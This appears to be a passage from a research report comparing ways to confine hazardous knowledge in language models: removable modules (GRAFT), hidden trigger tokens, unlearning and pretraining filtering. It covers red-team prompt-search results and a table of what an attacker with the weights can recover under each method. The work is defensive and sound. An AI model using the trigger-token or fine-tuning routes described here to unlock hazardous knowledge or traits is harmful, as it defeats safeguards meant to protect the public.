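GRAFT leaked less of the bad habit than a hidden token did on all three models, and in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task in the main experiments. An automated search for prompts that bring out reckless advice got believable dangerous answers from GRAFT's models at most 2.5% of the time, but up to 71% of the time from models with a hidden token.

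On Gemma, though, GRAFT lost most of the wanted trait. Africa and Holmes explain that the reckless examples also taught the model to add history, so deleting the forget neurons removed some of both traits. On OLMo, however, GRAFT kept more of the wanted trait than the token did, so this can't be the whole explanation. Gemma was also hard to train with GRAFT. Every run failed at the learning rate GRAFT's developers had used, and none of the rates Africa and Holmes tried kept the trait in more than 19% of answers on their tuning questions. They also flagged every bad example, so GRAFT could not benefit from its tolerance of missed ones.

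Something similar could happen with virology, where a paper that describes a dangerous method also contains harmless facts, and deleting a module might remove both. GRAFT's resistance to hostile prompts is encouraging for removable weights, but only if the model learned the hazardous knowledge through those weights. Adding a module to Qwen2.5-14B now would not move the biology knowledge already in its general weights into that module.

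A developer therefore has to decide before pretraining whether to use modules or filtering, but can add a token or use unlearning much later. In the table below, the largest unlearning test is by WMDP's developers on Yi-34B, and the largest filtering test is from *Deep Ignorance*.

| | Token | Unlearning | Filtering | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the hazardous knowledge sits | Throughout the weights | Often still in the weights, but suppressed | Outside the model, except for what the filter missed | Mostly in the module, with some in the general weights |
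| When the developer must commit | After pretraining | After pretraining | Before pretraining | Before pretraining |
| Can approved users get access? | Yes, by adding the token | Only through a separate copy of the original model | Only through a second model or supplied documents | Yes, by turning on the module |
| What an attacker with the weights gains | All of it, by inserting the token | Often most of it, after some fine-tuning | Little, without hazardous text to train on | All of it if the module is included, and about as little as with filtering if not |
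| Largest model tested | 14 billion weights | 34 billion | 6.9 billion | 5 billion for knowledge, 32 billion for behaviour |
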